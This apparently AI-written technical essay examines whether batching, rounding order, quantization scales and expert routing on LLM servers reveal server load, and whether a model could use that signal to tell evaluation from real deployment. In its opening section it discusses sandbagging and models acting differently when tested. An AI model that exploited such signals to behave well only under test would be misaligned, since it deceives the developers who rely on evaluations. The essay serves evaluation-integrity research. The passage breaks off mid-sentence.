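# Whether Server Load Can Tell a Language Model That It Is Deployed: Batch-Dependent Numerics in Tests and Production

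## The question, and how a server runs a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and most people reach one through a shared server that computes many users' requests together. Developers test a model before they release it, but the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in production, when the requests come from real users. Most concern about that assumption is that a test question may read like a test question. A less obvious difference is the server's load, the number of requests on it at a given moment. Load can change the last digits of the arithmetic behind each answer, and it may be quite different in a test run than in public use. The numbers inside the model could therefore contain evidence of where it is running. The question is whether a model, or someone watching its outputs, could use that evidence to tell production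 from a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a capability, separate from a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. This distinction matters here because a model might be able to detect a difference between test and production without ever using it.

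The ability matters because developers rely partly on test results to decide what to release and with which safeguards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) points out that capability and safety benchmarks both assume that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment. This assumption can fail if a model behaves well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model may also deliberately underperform when a test measures a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment for this kind of reason.

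One common way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to count how often it writes that it is in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this check but cautions that the absence of such statements is not evidence that the model is unaware. A model could likewise detect a signal in the arithmetic without ever mentioning it, and a developer could not remove that signal by writing more realistic prompts.

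### How a model chooses the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, but a 12-word German title in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) breaks into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

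Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The serving software must still pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes out about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

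However the software picks a token, it adds that token to the context, and the model computes new logits for the next one. A single different token early in an answer can therefore change the rest of it.

Commercial language model services return varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by the AI company Thinking Machines. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which in theory always gives exactly the same string for the same context and model, as Jurafsky and Martin write. In practice, the logits vary slightly between runs, even though the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

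In the toy example, a tiny shift in the logits doesn't change which token ranks first, because "all" leads by 0.3. If the two leading tokens had logits of 1.2000 and 1.1999, a near-tie, a shift in the fourth decimal place could swap them. When sampling, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below 0.44 gives "all" and one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the". If the software uses the same random number again, a tiny shift in the probabilities changes the choice only when that number is almost exactly on a boundary such as 0.44.

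### Why a server computes requests together

The model produces each set of logits in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. According to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026), two kinds of work dominate a layer: matrix multiplication and attention. Matrix multiplication combines the model's weights with the list of numbers that currently represents each token. Attention updates each token's representation with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. That information comes from two vectors per token, a key and a value.

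A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the key-value cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token per pass. Each pass adds one token's key and value to the cache and reads the whole cache, which saves the server from recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens. Any rounding in a key or value also stays in the cache and enters the computation of every later token in the answer.

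Serving one request at a time would waste the hardware. A decode step has to re-read the entire model from memory to produce one token, as *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating such servers, explains, and the GPU (the graphics processor that does the arithmetic) spends much of that time waiting for data. If 32 requests go through the pass together, the server reads the weights once for all of them. Ramani and Tantawi approximate the time that one pass takes as

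T(X) = α + Xδ

where X is the number of requests, α is a fixed cost that includes loading the weights, and δ is the average extra cost of each request. One decode step for 32 separate requests would take 32α + 32δ. Together they take α + 32δ, and since α is large, no commercial service can afford to ignore the difference.

A batch is the set of requests that a server computes together in one pass. Its size depends largely on server load, but memory limits how big it can get. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the serving software vLLM. It gives figures for a model with 13 billion weights, whose cache took 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request of 2,048 tokens. A GPU of the time could hold only a few tens of such requests, even if it used all its available memory for caches.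 The size of a batch therefore depends on how long the requests are as well as on how many people are sending them.

Modern servers use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after every pass and waiting requests can join. If a server instead ran each batch to the end before starting another, early requests would wait for late ones, and short answers would wait for long ones to finish, because requests arrive at different moments and answers differ greatly in length. Many servers also cut long prompts into chunks and process each chunk in the same pass as other users' decode steps. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as a result, the number of requests, the number of tokens and the mix of lengths can all change from one pass to the next.

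A 500-token answer needs roughly 500 decode passes. The request might share an early pass with three other requests, the hundredth with forty, and the last with none, depending on what other users have sent. The model's input includes no list of these other requests. Attention reads only the request's own cache, so no text leaks from one user to another. In exact arithmetic, the other requests would make no difference to the answer, except in some model designs that a later section covers.

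### Rounding, and the order of a sum

Computers do not do this arithmetic exactly. They use floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The sum or product of two floating-point numbers is generally not itself a floating-point number (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, *Floating-point arithmetic*, 2023), so the hardware has to round it to one that is.

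The coarseness of the rounding depends on the number format. Single precision, a common standard, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The bfloat16 format, which hardware makers introduced for neural networks because it is compact and still covers a huge range of magnitudes, keeps only 8. The next number after 1 in bfloat16 is 1 + 1/128, and between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers, so it cannot represent 257.

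Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. Imagine, as Thinking Machines do, a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, and let it add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the two small numbers make 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), which means that floating-point addition is not associative. The machine followed its rules correctly both times. In the first order it rounded away each 4 separately, while in the second it added the 4s together first, and their sum was large enough to change the result. Sums with more terms have more possible results. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

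A forward pass consists largely of sums like these, only longer. In the 13-billion-weight model above, the vector that represents a token holds 5,120 numbers, and a single entry in a matrix product can be a sum of 5,120 terms. A GPU may split such a sum among parallel workers and combine their partial results, and how it does so can depend on how much other work is in the batch. Zhao and colleagues give a small example in which the hardware adds four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d) when a request runs alone, and as a + b + c + d, from left to right, when it runs with three others. The last digits of the result may therefore differ for the same request. The next section explains when this happens and what a server needs for batch invariance, which means that a request's results do not depend on the other requests in its batch.

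These differences are deterministic, although they look random to a user. Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result. If a larger batch changes the last digit of a logit, somebody who knew the software well enough might be able to infer from that digit that the batch had grown. A load signal, meaning any information about server load in the numbers that the server computes for one request, is therefore conceivable.

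### The four links

A changed last digit could lead a model to behave well in tests and badly in production only if four conditions all hold.

1. **Load changes the numbers.** The same request must produce different digits when the server is busy and when it is quiet.
2. **Load differs between tests and production in a way the numbers reveal.** If tests ran under the same mix of loads as real traffic, the digits would say nothing about which was which. Nor would they if the two loads differed but led the server to add everything up in the same order.
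3. **The model can sense the difference.** The model has no second copy of its own logits, computed on an idle server, to compare with. Something in its ordinary computation would have to respond to shifts that are usually too small to change a word.
4. **Its behaviour comes to depend on it.** Training, or someone's deliberate design, would have to connect that response to what the model does.

An outside observer who wants to tell from a model's outputs whether the server is busy with real traffic needs only the first two links to hold. A developer who relies on test results has reason to worry about load only if every link holds. The following sections examine each link in turn, and then whether changes to the serving software can break the first one.

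## How other requests change the rounding of an answer

A common explanation for varying answers at temperature 0 is that a GPU's cores work in parallel and finish in a random order. If 100 cores each hold one number of a sum, an operation called an atomic add lets each core add its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not in what order. Rounding depends on the order, so two runs on identical inputs can give different totals.

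If language models worked like this, the last digits of a logit would depend mostly on which core finished first and would carry little information about load. Thinking Machines rejected this explanation for the forward pass. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were bit-for-bit identical, even though the GPU was working in parallel and rounding throughout.

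The reason is that a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one by itself. When several cores have to share a sum, programmers can fix the order in which the parts are added. For example, five cores might each add 20 of the 100 numbers, and then a single step adds the five partial results in the same order every time. This barely slows most operations.

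### The same batch gives the same bits

Run-to-run determinism means that computing the same full batch again gives the same bits. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes it as the default for sums in one of NVIDIA's core software libraries. Programmers can choose a looser setting for speed, or a stricter one that gives identical results on different GPUs. NVIDIA makes a similar promise for cuBLAS, its matrix multiplication library. According to NVIDIA documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, results are the same at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but may change between software versions.

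The property also holds for whole models. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs were almost always bit-for-bit identical as long as the hardware type, software, number format, parallel setup and batch size stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also agreed.

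There are exceptions. Cankaya found random variation in some kernels that unpack weights from low-precision integers, and traced it to atomic adds in their code. Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, found another case in vLLM's handling of LoRA adapters, which are small extra matrices that specialize a model for a task. One of the kernels involved uses atomic adds, and when they replayed identical inputs through it, the outputs differed in 97.61% of comparisons. On a server that runs such a kernel, random variation makes any effect of load harder to detect.

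A server can therefore be deterministic while its users get varying answers. Repeating the whole batch of requests would give the same results, but a user controls only one request in it. Thinking Machines concluded that this is the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0. A service that runs on CPUs or Google's TPUs instead of GPUs would have the same problem.

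These servers are deterministic but not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines demonstrated the difference by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplying only its first row by that second matrix. In exact arithmetic, the first row of the result is the same either way. On the GPU, the two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs were extreme, since each entry of the result was a sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million, that largely cancelled out. The discrepancy was the same every time the program ran, so the multiplication was deterministic even though it was not batch-invariant.

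### Batch size, position and composition

Batches can differ in how many requests they contain, where a given request sits, and what the other requests are like. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) call a kernel batch-invariant only if none of these differences affects the request's bits.

A request's position within a batch rarely affects its result. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed in *LLM-42* that most kernels add numbers in the same order for every row of a batch, and change that order only when the batch's shape changes. One exception is stream-K, a matrix multiplication method that divides the sums differently in different parts of the output to spread the work more evenly.

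The text of the other requests has no effect on the rounding. Cankaya kept one request fixed while varying the batch around it, and changing the neighbours' tokens did not change that request's results in any experiment. The neighbours' lengths can matter, because some kernels schedule their work according to the total amount of cached text in the batch. The rounding could therefore reveal that a server is handling many requests, or long ones, but not what those requests are about.

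### Why the order changes with the size of the batch

A GPU is fast only when most of its cores are in use. A large batch has more independent sums than cores, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch may have fewer sums than cores, in which case the kernel splits each sum among several cores and takes the extra step of combining their partial results.

For example, this affects the rounding when the earlier machine, which keeps three significant digits, adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4.

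- **Large batch, one core per sum.** The core adds the numbers in order. 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with the second 4 and the third, so the result is 1000.
- **Small batch, two cores per sum.** One core adds 1000 + 4 and gets 1000. The other adds 4 + 4 and gets 8. The combined total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

The exact answer is 1012. Splitting the sum gave a more accurate result here, but it can give a less accurate one with other numbers. The same four numbers always give 1000 on a busy server and 1010 on a quiet one.

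The forward pass has three main operations that add up long lists of numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. The batch size can change the order of addition in each.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales the vector that represents a token, so that its entries keep a standard overall size from layer to layer. For a vector with entries x₁ to x_d, it computes

xᵢ · wᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

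where wᵢ is a weight that the model learned in training. The sum under the root has one term for each entry of the vector, often several thousand. It includes nothing from any other token.

With a large batch, the kernel gives each token to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several tokens in turn, so going from 200 tokens to 2,000 doesn't change the order of additions within each sum. With a small batch, this method would leave most of the GPU idle. For example, a decode step for four requests involves only four tokens, which would occupy only 4 of an H100's 132 cores. A kernel tuned for speed will instead split each token's sum among several cores, as in the example above.

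### Matrix multiplication

The matrix of token vectors has one row for each token in the pass. This means one row per request in decode, and one row for every token in all the prompts combined in prefill.

The usual kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in the tile from beginning to end. Thinking Machines give the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output. Tiles of 128 by 128 divide it into 64 pieces, enough for fewer than half of an H100's cores. One way to occupy the rest is split-K, which divides the K terms of each sum into sections and gives them to different cores. Kernels use split-K mostly when the output is small. Since a model's weight matrices tend to be wide, even a moderate batch may produce enough tiles to make it unnecessary.

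LoRA adapters are an extreme case because their output has only a few columns. Balusamy and Mohan measured one such multiplication for a single token on a GPU with 188 cores. Without split-K, there were only 3 blocks of work to distribute among the cores. Splitting each sum into eight parts raised this to 24 blocks and reduced the time from 14.16 to 4.08 microseconds. A speedup this large helps explain why engineers let the order of addition vary.

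In the version of vLLM that they examined, this kernel splits each sum into 64 sections when the pass has fewer than 128 tokens, and into 8 when it has 128 or more. One extra request can therefore regroup the additions for all the others. When Balusamy and Mohan combined the sections in a fixed order instead of with atomic adds, the random variation disappeared. They note that the result may still differ from that of an unsplit sum. The fixed order makes results repeatable only for a given number of sections, so splitting a sum into 8 sections may still give a different result from splitting it into 64.

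A second source of variation in matrix multiplication is the tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. On the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the circuit adds eight products at a time to a running total, and a typical instruction does this twice. The order of addition inside an instruction is built into the chip, but software can switch to an instruction that adds differently. An instruction designed for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast kernel uses a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. The rounding can therefore change with the batch size even when no sum is split.

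### Attention

In attention, some of the sums run over all the earlier tokens of a request, so they get longer with every token the model reads or writes. The kernel works through the cached keys and values in blocks and keeps a running total, which it rescales whenever a new block contains a higher attention score than any before it. Where the blocks are divided can therefore affect the rounding.

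During decode, each request has only one new token, so there is little work to divide among the cores. Attention runs in several parallel parts, or heads, and the number of independent pieces of work is the number of requests times the number of heads that have their own keys and values. A single request to a model with eight of these heads therefore produces eight pieces. Llopart Font, Hernando and España-Bonet (2026), in *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization in FlashAttention-3 Low-Head-Count Decoding*, point out that eight pieces would occupy only about 6% of an H100.

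Split-KV solves this by dividing the cache. If a request has 1,000 cached tokens and the kernel wants four-way parallelism, four cores each process 250 tokens, and a final step combines their results. When the batch has enough requests to fill the GPU, the kernel reduces the number of splits, often to one. Modular's *hip mha decoding num partitions*, a documentation page for an inference engine, describes a similar rule for AMD chips. The rule uses few splits once the heads and requests alone can fill the processor.

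Bao and colleagues print the code of an attention kernel that splits its work according to the number of requests. They found it while studying 83 kernels written by AI agents, 19 of which were not batch-invariant. Without splitting, the kernel has 8 blocks of work per request. If the requests' caches are long, the target is 528 blocks, or four per core on an H100. The kernel divides 528 by the number of unsplit blocks, rounds up, and allows at most 64 splits. For *b* requests with long caches, the number of splits is therefore 66/*b*, rounded up, but never more than 64.

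| Requests in the batch | Splits per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 17–21 | 4 |
| 22–32 | 3 |
| 33–65 | 2 |
| 66 or more | 1 |

These figures apply when the caches average, say, 100 pages, where a page is a fixed-size piece of cache memory. Two splits divide the sums for a 100-page request into halves of 50 pages, and three splits put the boundaries after pages 33 and 66. Going from 32 requests to 33 therefore regroups the additions, but going from 33 to 65 does not.

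Under the same rule, the neighbours' lengths can also matter. If the average cache drops below 32 pages, the rule lowers the kernel's target to 264 blocks. Eight requests get nine splits each when their caches average 40 pages, but only five when they average 20. A long request's sums could therefore be regrouped if several short requests replaced its longer neighbours, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

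FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, limits this effect. According to Llopart Font and colleagues, it never splits a cache of 512 tokens or fewer, however small the batch. Its split count therefore does not vary with load at the start of a short conversation.

The way a request's tokens were processed can also change the grouping. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for batch-invariant serving, compares a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 with one that prefills all 150. The text is identical, but the kernel groups the keys differently. This can easily happen in a chat, where the model generates an answer token by token and then receives it back as part of the next prompt.

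Many servers keep the keys and values of earlier prompts so that a new request with the same beginning can skip that part of prefill. Reusing them can change the rounding. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, and 80 of a prompt's 128 tokens are already cached. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, as one of vLLM's kernels does, the 80 cached tokens take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two. Without the cache, the whole prompt would take four blocks, and the order of addition would be different. Whether a prompt is still cached depends partly on other users, because a busy server has less memory for old prompts. A busy server may also cut long prompts into different chunks to fit them in with other work.

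Models that run on several GPUs have one more kind of sum. Each GPU computes part of a result, and a step called all-reduce adds the parts together. Some methods pass the numbers around in a ring, which can lead to a different order for different parts of the data, while others use a fixed tree. Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues list which operations keep a request's bits unchanged:

| Operation | Unaffected by batch size | Unaffected by position in a batch of fixed shape |
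|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, standard kernels | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication, cuBLAS | No | Yes |
| Attention without splits | Yes | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |
| All-reduce, ring | No | No |
| All-reduce, fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

### How the software selects a kernel

So far it may look as though the problem lies inside the individual kernels. Xin and colleagues show that this is only half of it. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant as long as their settings stay the same, but the serving software picks the kernel and its settings anew for each batch. They identify four such choices in vLLM and SGLang, another popular inference engine:

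- The split count in FlashAttention-3 depends on the batch as a whole, much as in the table above.
- So does the width of the tiles in which it processes the keys.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, the experts. For the matrix multiplications in these experts, the software has a table of settings for different numbers of tokens, and it uses the row closest to the number in the current pass. SGLang's tuning procedure covers 18 token counts.
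- The all-reduce method depends on how many bytes the GPUs have to exchange, which grows with the number of tokens.

To state what a server would need in order to avoid all this, Xin and colleagues write the output of a request as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here *y* is the output, *x* is the prompt, and *s* is the seed that determines the random draws in sampling. *M* is the model's code and weights. *D* is the deployment, which includes the inference engine and its version, the type of GPU, and how the model is split across the GPUs. *T* is a list of kernel settings that their system fixes before it starts serving and does not change afterward. An ordinary server has no such list. *B* is the state of the batch: the other requests, the row this request occupies, and how much of its prompt the server has already cached.

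Run-to-run determinism means that the same values of all six inputs always give the same *y*. Batch invariance is a stronger requirement. It means that

F(x, s; M, D, T; B) = F(x, s; M, D, T; B′)

for every pair of batch states *B* and *B′*, with both sides equal to the last bit. A load signal can exist only if this equation fails for some pair of states that differ in load.

Xin and colleagues also give two conditions that together guarantee batch invariance. Each kernel, once its settings are fixed, must add up a request's numbers in an order that depends only on that request, and the choice of kernels and settings must not depend on the batch. A server that meets only the first condition can still produce different bits under different loads, because it may switch between batch-invariant kernels that round differently. The guarantee assumes that the mathematics for one request doesn't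 involve the others. Some forms of quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) and limits on how many tokens each expert can process violate that assumption.

### Why the signal comes in steps

Software selects kernels by thresholds, so as a server gets busier, the bits of an answer stay the same over a range of loads and then change abruptly. In decode, Cankaya found groups of neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, that gave a request exactly the same results. For a given text length, the groups were the same for every prompt.

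Recording GPU work in advance, a common way to speed up decode, produces more of these groups. Starting each small GPU program, or kernel, separately takes time, so engines record the whole sequence for certain batch sizes and replay it. If the current batch has 31 tokens and the nearest recording is for 32, the engine adds a dummy token, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Any kernel chosen only by the padded size will then handle batches of 31 and 32 tokens in the same way. Attention can still differ, since padding doesn't change the lengths of the real requests.

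Crossing a threshold doesn't always change the result. Xin and colleagues found that all 18 expert settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave bit-for-bit the same results as the single setting that SGLang uses in its deterministic mode. But in a model with smaller attention heads, two tile widths for attention disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens). An engineer can't tell from the source code which of these switches is harmless, and so has to measure them.

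The length of the text also matters, with opposite effects in the two phases. In prefill, Cankaya's differences between batch sizes shrank as prompts grew and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt fills the GPU by itself, so additional requests no longer affect which kernel runs. In decode, two batch sizes agreed less often as texts got longer. Cankaya cites a usage study by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which the average prompt had about 5,400 tokens. If the 4,000-token threshold is typical, many real requests would pick up most of their trace of the server's load during decode.

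A single threshold separates only two ranges of load, but a model's operations can switch kernels at different loads. Under the attention rule in the table above, decode steps with 70 and 140 requests both use one split, so attention doesn't distinguish them. If the model also has a LoRA adapter with a threshold at 128 tokens, the adapter's kernel does. Together, the thresholds can therefore divide load into narrower ranges than those of any one kernel. These ranges may also be quite irregular. Cankaya saw no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS assigns kernels to matrix sizes and had to record the assignments in a catalogue. Such a catalogue is valid only for one type of GPU and one set of software versions. Between two versions of NVIDIA's software, Cankaya measured changes of 1–5% in a model's internal values, apparently because the newer library chose different kernels.

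Tests and production can run at different loads without any difference in rounding. Under the attention rule above, a test that keeps 40 requests in the batch is indistinguishable from production traffic with 60, because both get two splits. A test with 8 requests would get nine splits, and its sums could round differently from those in production. Even then, a difference in one pass reveals only the range the load was in during that pass, though a long answer goes through hundreds of passes.

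## Cases where other requests change more than the rounding

In some configurations, the other requests in a batch would change a request's result even in exact arithmetic, because the formula for that result includes numbers from the other requests. The load signal can then be much larger than a change in the last digit, and fixing the reduction order would not remove it.

### One scale for the whole batch

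Developers quantize a model to save memory and time. The weights don't change, so developers can convert them to fewer bits once, before serving. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes for the current tokens, differ in every pass. To store them as 8-bit integers, the software has to set the range that the 256 levels cover. Static quantization fixes this range in advance from sample data, while dynamic quantization calculates it from the activations during each pass.

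Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, give a standard formula for the dynamic case. Let X be a table of activations with one row per token. The scale α is the distance between neighbouring levels, and the zero point β is the level that represents 0:

α = (max(X) − min(X)) / 255

β = −round(min(X) / α)

The software stores each activation *x* as round(*x*/α + β), clipped to the range 0 to 255. In per-tensor quantization, X contains the tokens of every request in the batch, so they all share one scale. ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, defines this operation as *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, which also produces a single scale for a whole table.

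Suppose request A has one token with the activations −0.98, 0.26, 0.34 and 1.57. When A runs alone, the range is 2.55 and the scale is 0.01. If request B joins the batch with an activation of 24.52, the range grows to 25.50 and the scale to 0.1.

| A's activation | Value after quantization, A alone | Value after quantization, A with B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.98 | −0.98 | −1.0 |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
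| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.6 |

Two of A's activations, 0.26 and 0.34, have become identical. The second has moved by 0.04, about 20 times the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size.

Integer formats have evenly spaced levels, so one large activation makes the whole grid coarser. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, has closely spaced values near zero and wider gaps further out. In FP8, a large activation from another request changes where A's numbers fall on the grid, and the smallest numbers lose the most precision.

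An additional request can widen the range but never narrow it, so the scale tends to grow with the number of requests. Unlike the rounding differences in the previous section, the scale also depends on the requests' text, and a single request with an extreme activation could coarsen the grid more than dozens of ordinary ones. This makes the signal larger than the rounding signal but a less reliable measure of load.

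The software computes a new scale in each quantized layer, and the request that sets the range in one layer may not set it in the next. Effects from different layers could partly cancel. Foerster and colleagues tested whether the effect reaches the output, using batches of two requests on three small language models with 1 million to 135 million weights. Changing the tokens in one request almost always changed the other request's log-probabilities. They counted any difference above about a millionth, so the experiment does not show that the effect is large.

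Their April 2026 survey of serving software lists per-tensor scales as the default when an operator turns on vLLM's FP8 mode for quantizing a model as it loads, or the dynamic quantization tools in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang offers them as an option, but its main 8-bit modes use per-token scales, as do DeepSpeed and vLLM models prepared with a separate compression tool.

The entry for vLLM needs a qualification. According to vLLM's documentation page *Online Quantization*, the per-tensor mode uses per-token scales for ordinary linear layers on some GPUs, including the H100's Hopper generation. vLLM's source code has a similar rule for those layers, but for the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models it specifies one dynamic scale per tensor unless the weights use block quantization. On the same GPU, the per-tensor setting could therefore introduce a dependence on other requests in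 a mixture-of-experts model but not in a dense model, which has no experts.

Per-token quantization removes the dependence by computing α and β separately for each row of X. In the example, A's scale would stay at 0.01 whatever B contained. A static scale also works, because it is constant. B's activation of 24.52 might then fall outside the range and be clipped, but that would affect only B. Some engines compute scales for even smaller groups, such as 128 activations of a single token, and these scales don't depend on other requests either.

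Engineers have little reason to keep shared scales in a language model server. Foerster and colleagues note that per-token scales can be faster as well as more accurate, because finding the largest activation in a whole batch requires the GPU's cores to coordinate. vLLM's *PTPC-FP8*, a post about AMD GPUs, reports similar speed and better accuracy for per-token scales. With split sums, by contrast, the dependence on load comes from an optimization that makes serving faster. SGLang's documentation still lists per-tensor scales alongside per-token ones for a 4-bit format, but a per-tensor scale creates a dependence on other requests only if the engine computes it from the current batch.

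### When an expert runs out of room

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. Usually, the *k* experts with the highest scores process the token. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, write the result as

y = Σ (Rᵢ(x) / Σ Rⱼ(x)) · Eᵢ(x)

where *x* is the token's vector, Rᵢ(x) is the router's score for expert *i*, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. Both sums run over the set S of selected experts. If S contains the top *k* experts for *x*, nothing in the formula refers to another token. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use this basic design. Other requests can then affect the result only through rounding, which might tip a near-tie between two experts.

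The dependence appears when S is a function of the batch. One way this happens is through a capacity limit, which gives each expert a fixed number of places so that the hardware can process equally sized blocks. A typical limit is

C = c · Bk / N

rounded up, where B is the number of tokens in the pass, N is the number of experts, and *c* is a safety margin. With 16 tokens, 128 experts and 8 experts per token, the average expert receives one token. If *c* is 2, each expert has two places. When the router assigns three tokens to the same expert, one has to go without it, and the software either skips that expert for the token or substitutes another.

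A request that decodes alone can never exceed this limit, because its single token takes at most one place at any expert. An overflow during decode is therefore a sign that the request shares its batch with others. Overflow can also do noticeable damage. Foerster and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hayes, Shumailov and Yona in which overflowing experts degraded the outputs of other requests in the batch.

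In expert-choice routing, the dependence on other requests is part of the model's design. The software selects the highest-scoring tokens in the batch for each expert, instead of selecting experts for each token. This guarantees every expert the same amount of work, but the same token may go through many experts in one batch and few in another, depending on how its scores compare with those of the other tokens.

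### Choosing experts for the whole batch

Other methods change the routing only at serving time, to reduce memory traffic. A decode step has to load the weights of every expert that at least one token uses. If each of B tokens used *k* of N experts at random, the expected number of different experts would be

N · (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ)

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, this gives 8 experts for a single request, 82 for 16 requests and 126 for 64. Real routing is less even. Tokens often concentrate on some of the experts, which reduces the total (*SlimWise*, 2026). Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of about 49 experts in batches of up to 16. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% of all experts at a batch size of 32 and 95% at 64. The time an expert layer takes grows almost linearly with the number of experts loaded, so loading fewer makes decoding faster.

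OEA, a method from Oncescu and colleagues, loads the top few experts for each token, then fills the token's remaining places with the best experts already loaded for other tokens. Suppose a model normally uses four experts per token, and OEA guarantees the top two. For one token, the router ranks the experts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

- **Alone:** the token gets only experts 1 and 2.
- **With a neighbour whose top experts are 4 and 6:** it gets 1, 2, 4 and 6.
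- **With a neighbour whose top experts are 3 and 4:** it gets 1, 2, 3 and 4, as in ordinary routing.

The difference can be large enough to affect whether the model solves a problem. Oncescu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with three guaranteed experts alone, and with those three plus the extra ones from other requests. A request decoding alone would get only the three guaranteed experts.

| Benchmark | Three experts only (%) | With experts from a batch of up to 16 (%) | Ordinary routing (%) |
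|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, competition mathematics | 51.2 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 45.7 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.1 | 93.5 | 92.8 |

On such a server, a model could be much worse at mathematics at a quiet hour than at a busy one, with the same weights and prompt. An operator could prevent this by guaranteeing more experts when the batch is small, which Oncescu and colleagues suggest for future work. The routing rule would then depend explicitly on load.

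The mix of requests also affects routing. Similar tokens tend to use the same experts, so a batch of them has fewer extra experts to share. Oncescu and colleagues point out that their benchmark batches contained similar tokens, and that a more varied batch would bring the result closer to ordinary routing. A test run that fills a server with questions from one benchmark could therefore get different routing from production traffic, even at the same batch size.

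Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, instead set a fixed budget of experts for the whole batch. Their method estimates how much the layer's output would change if it left out a given expert *u*:

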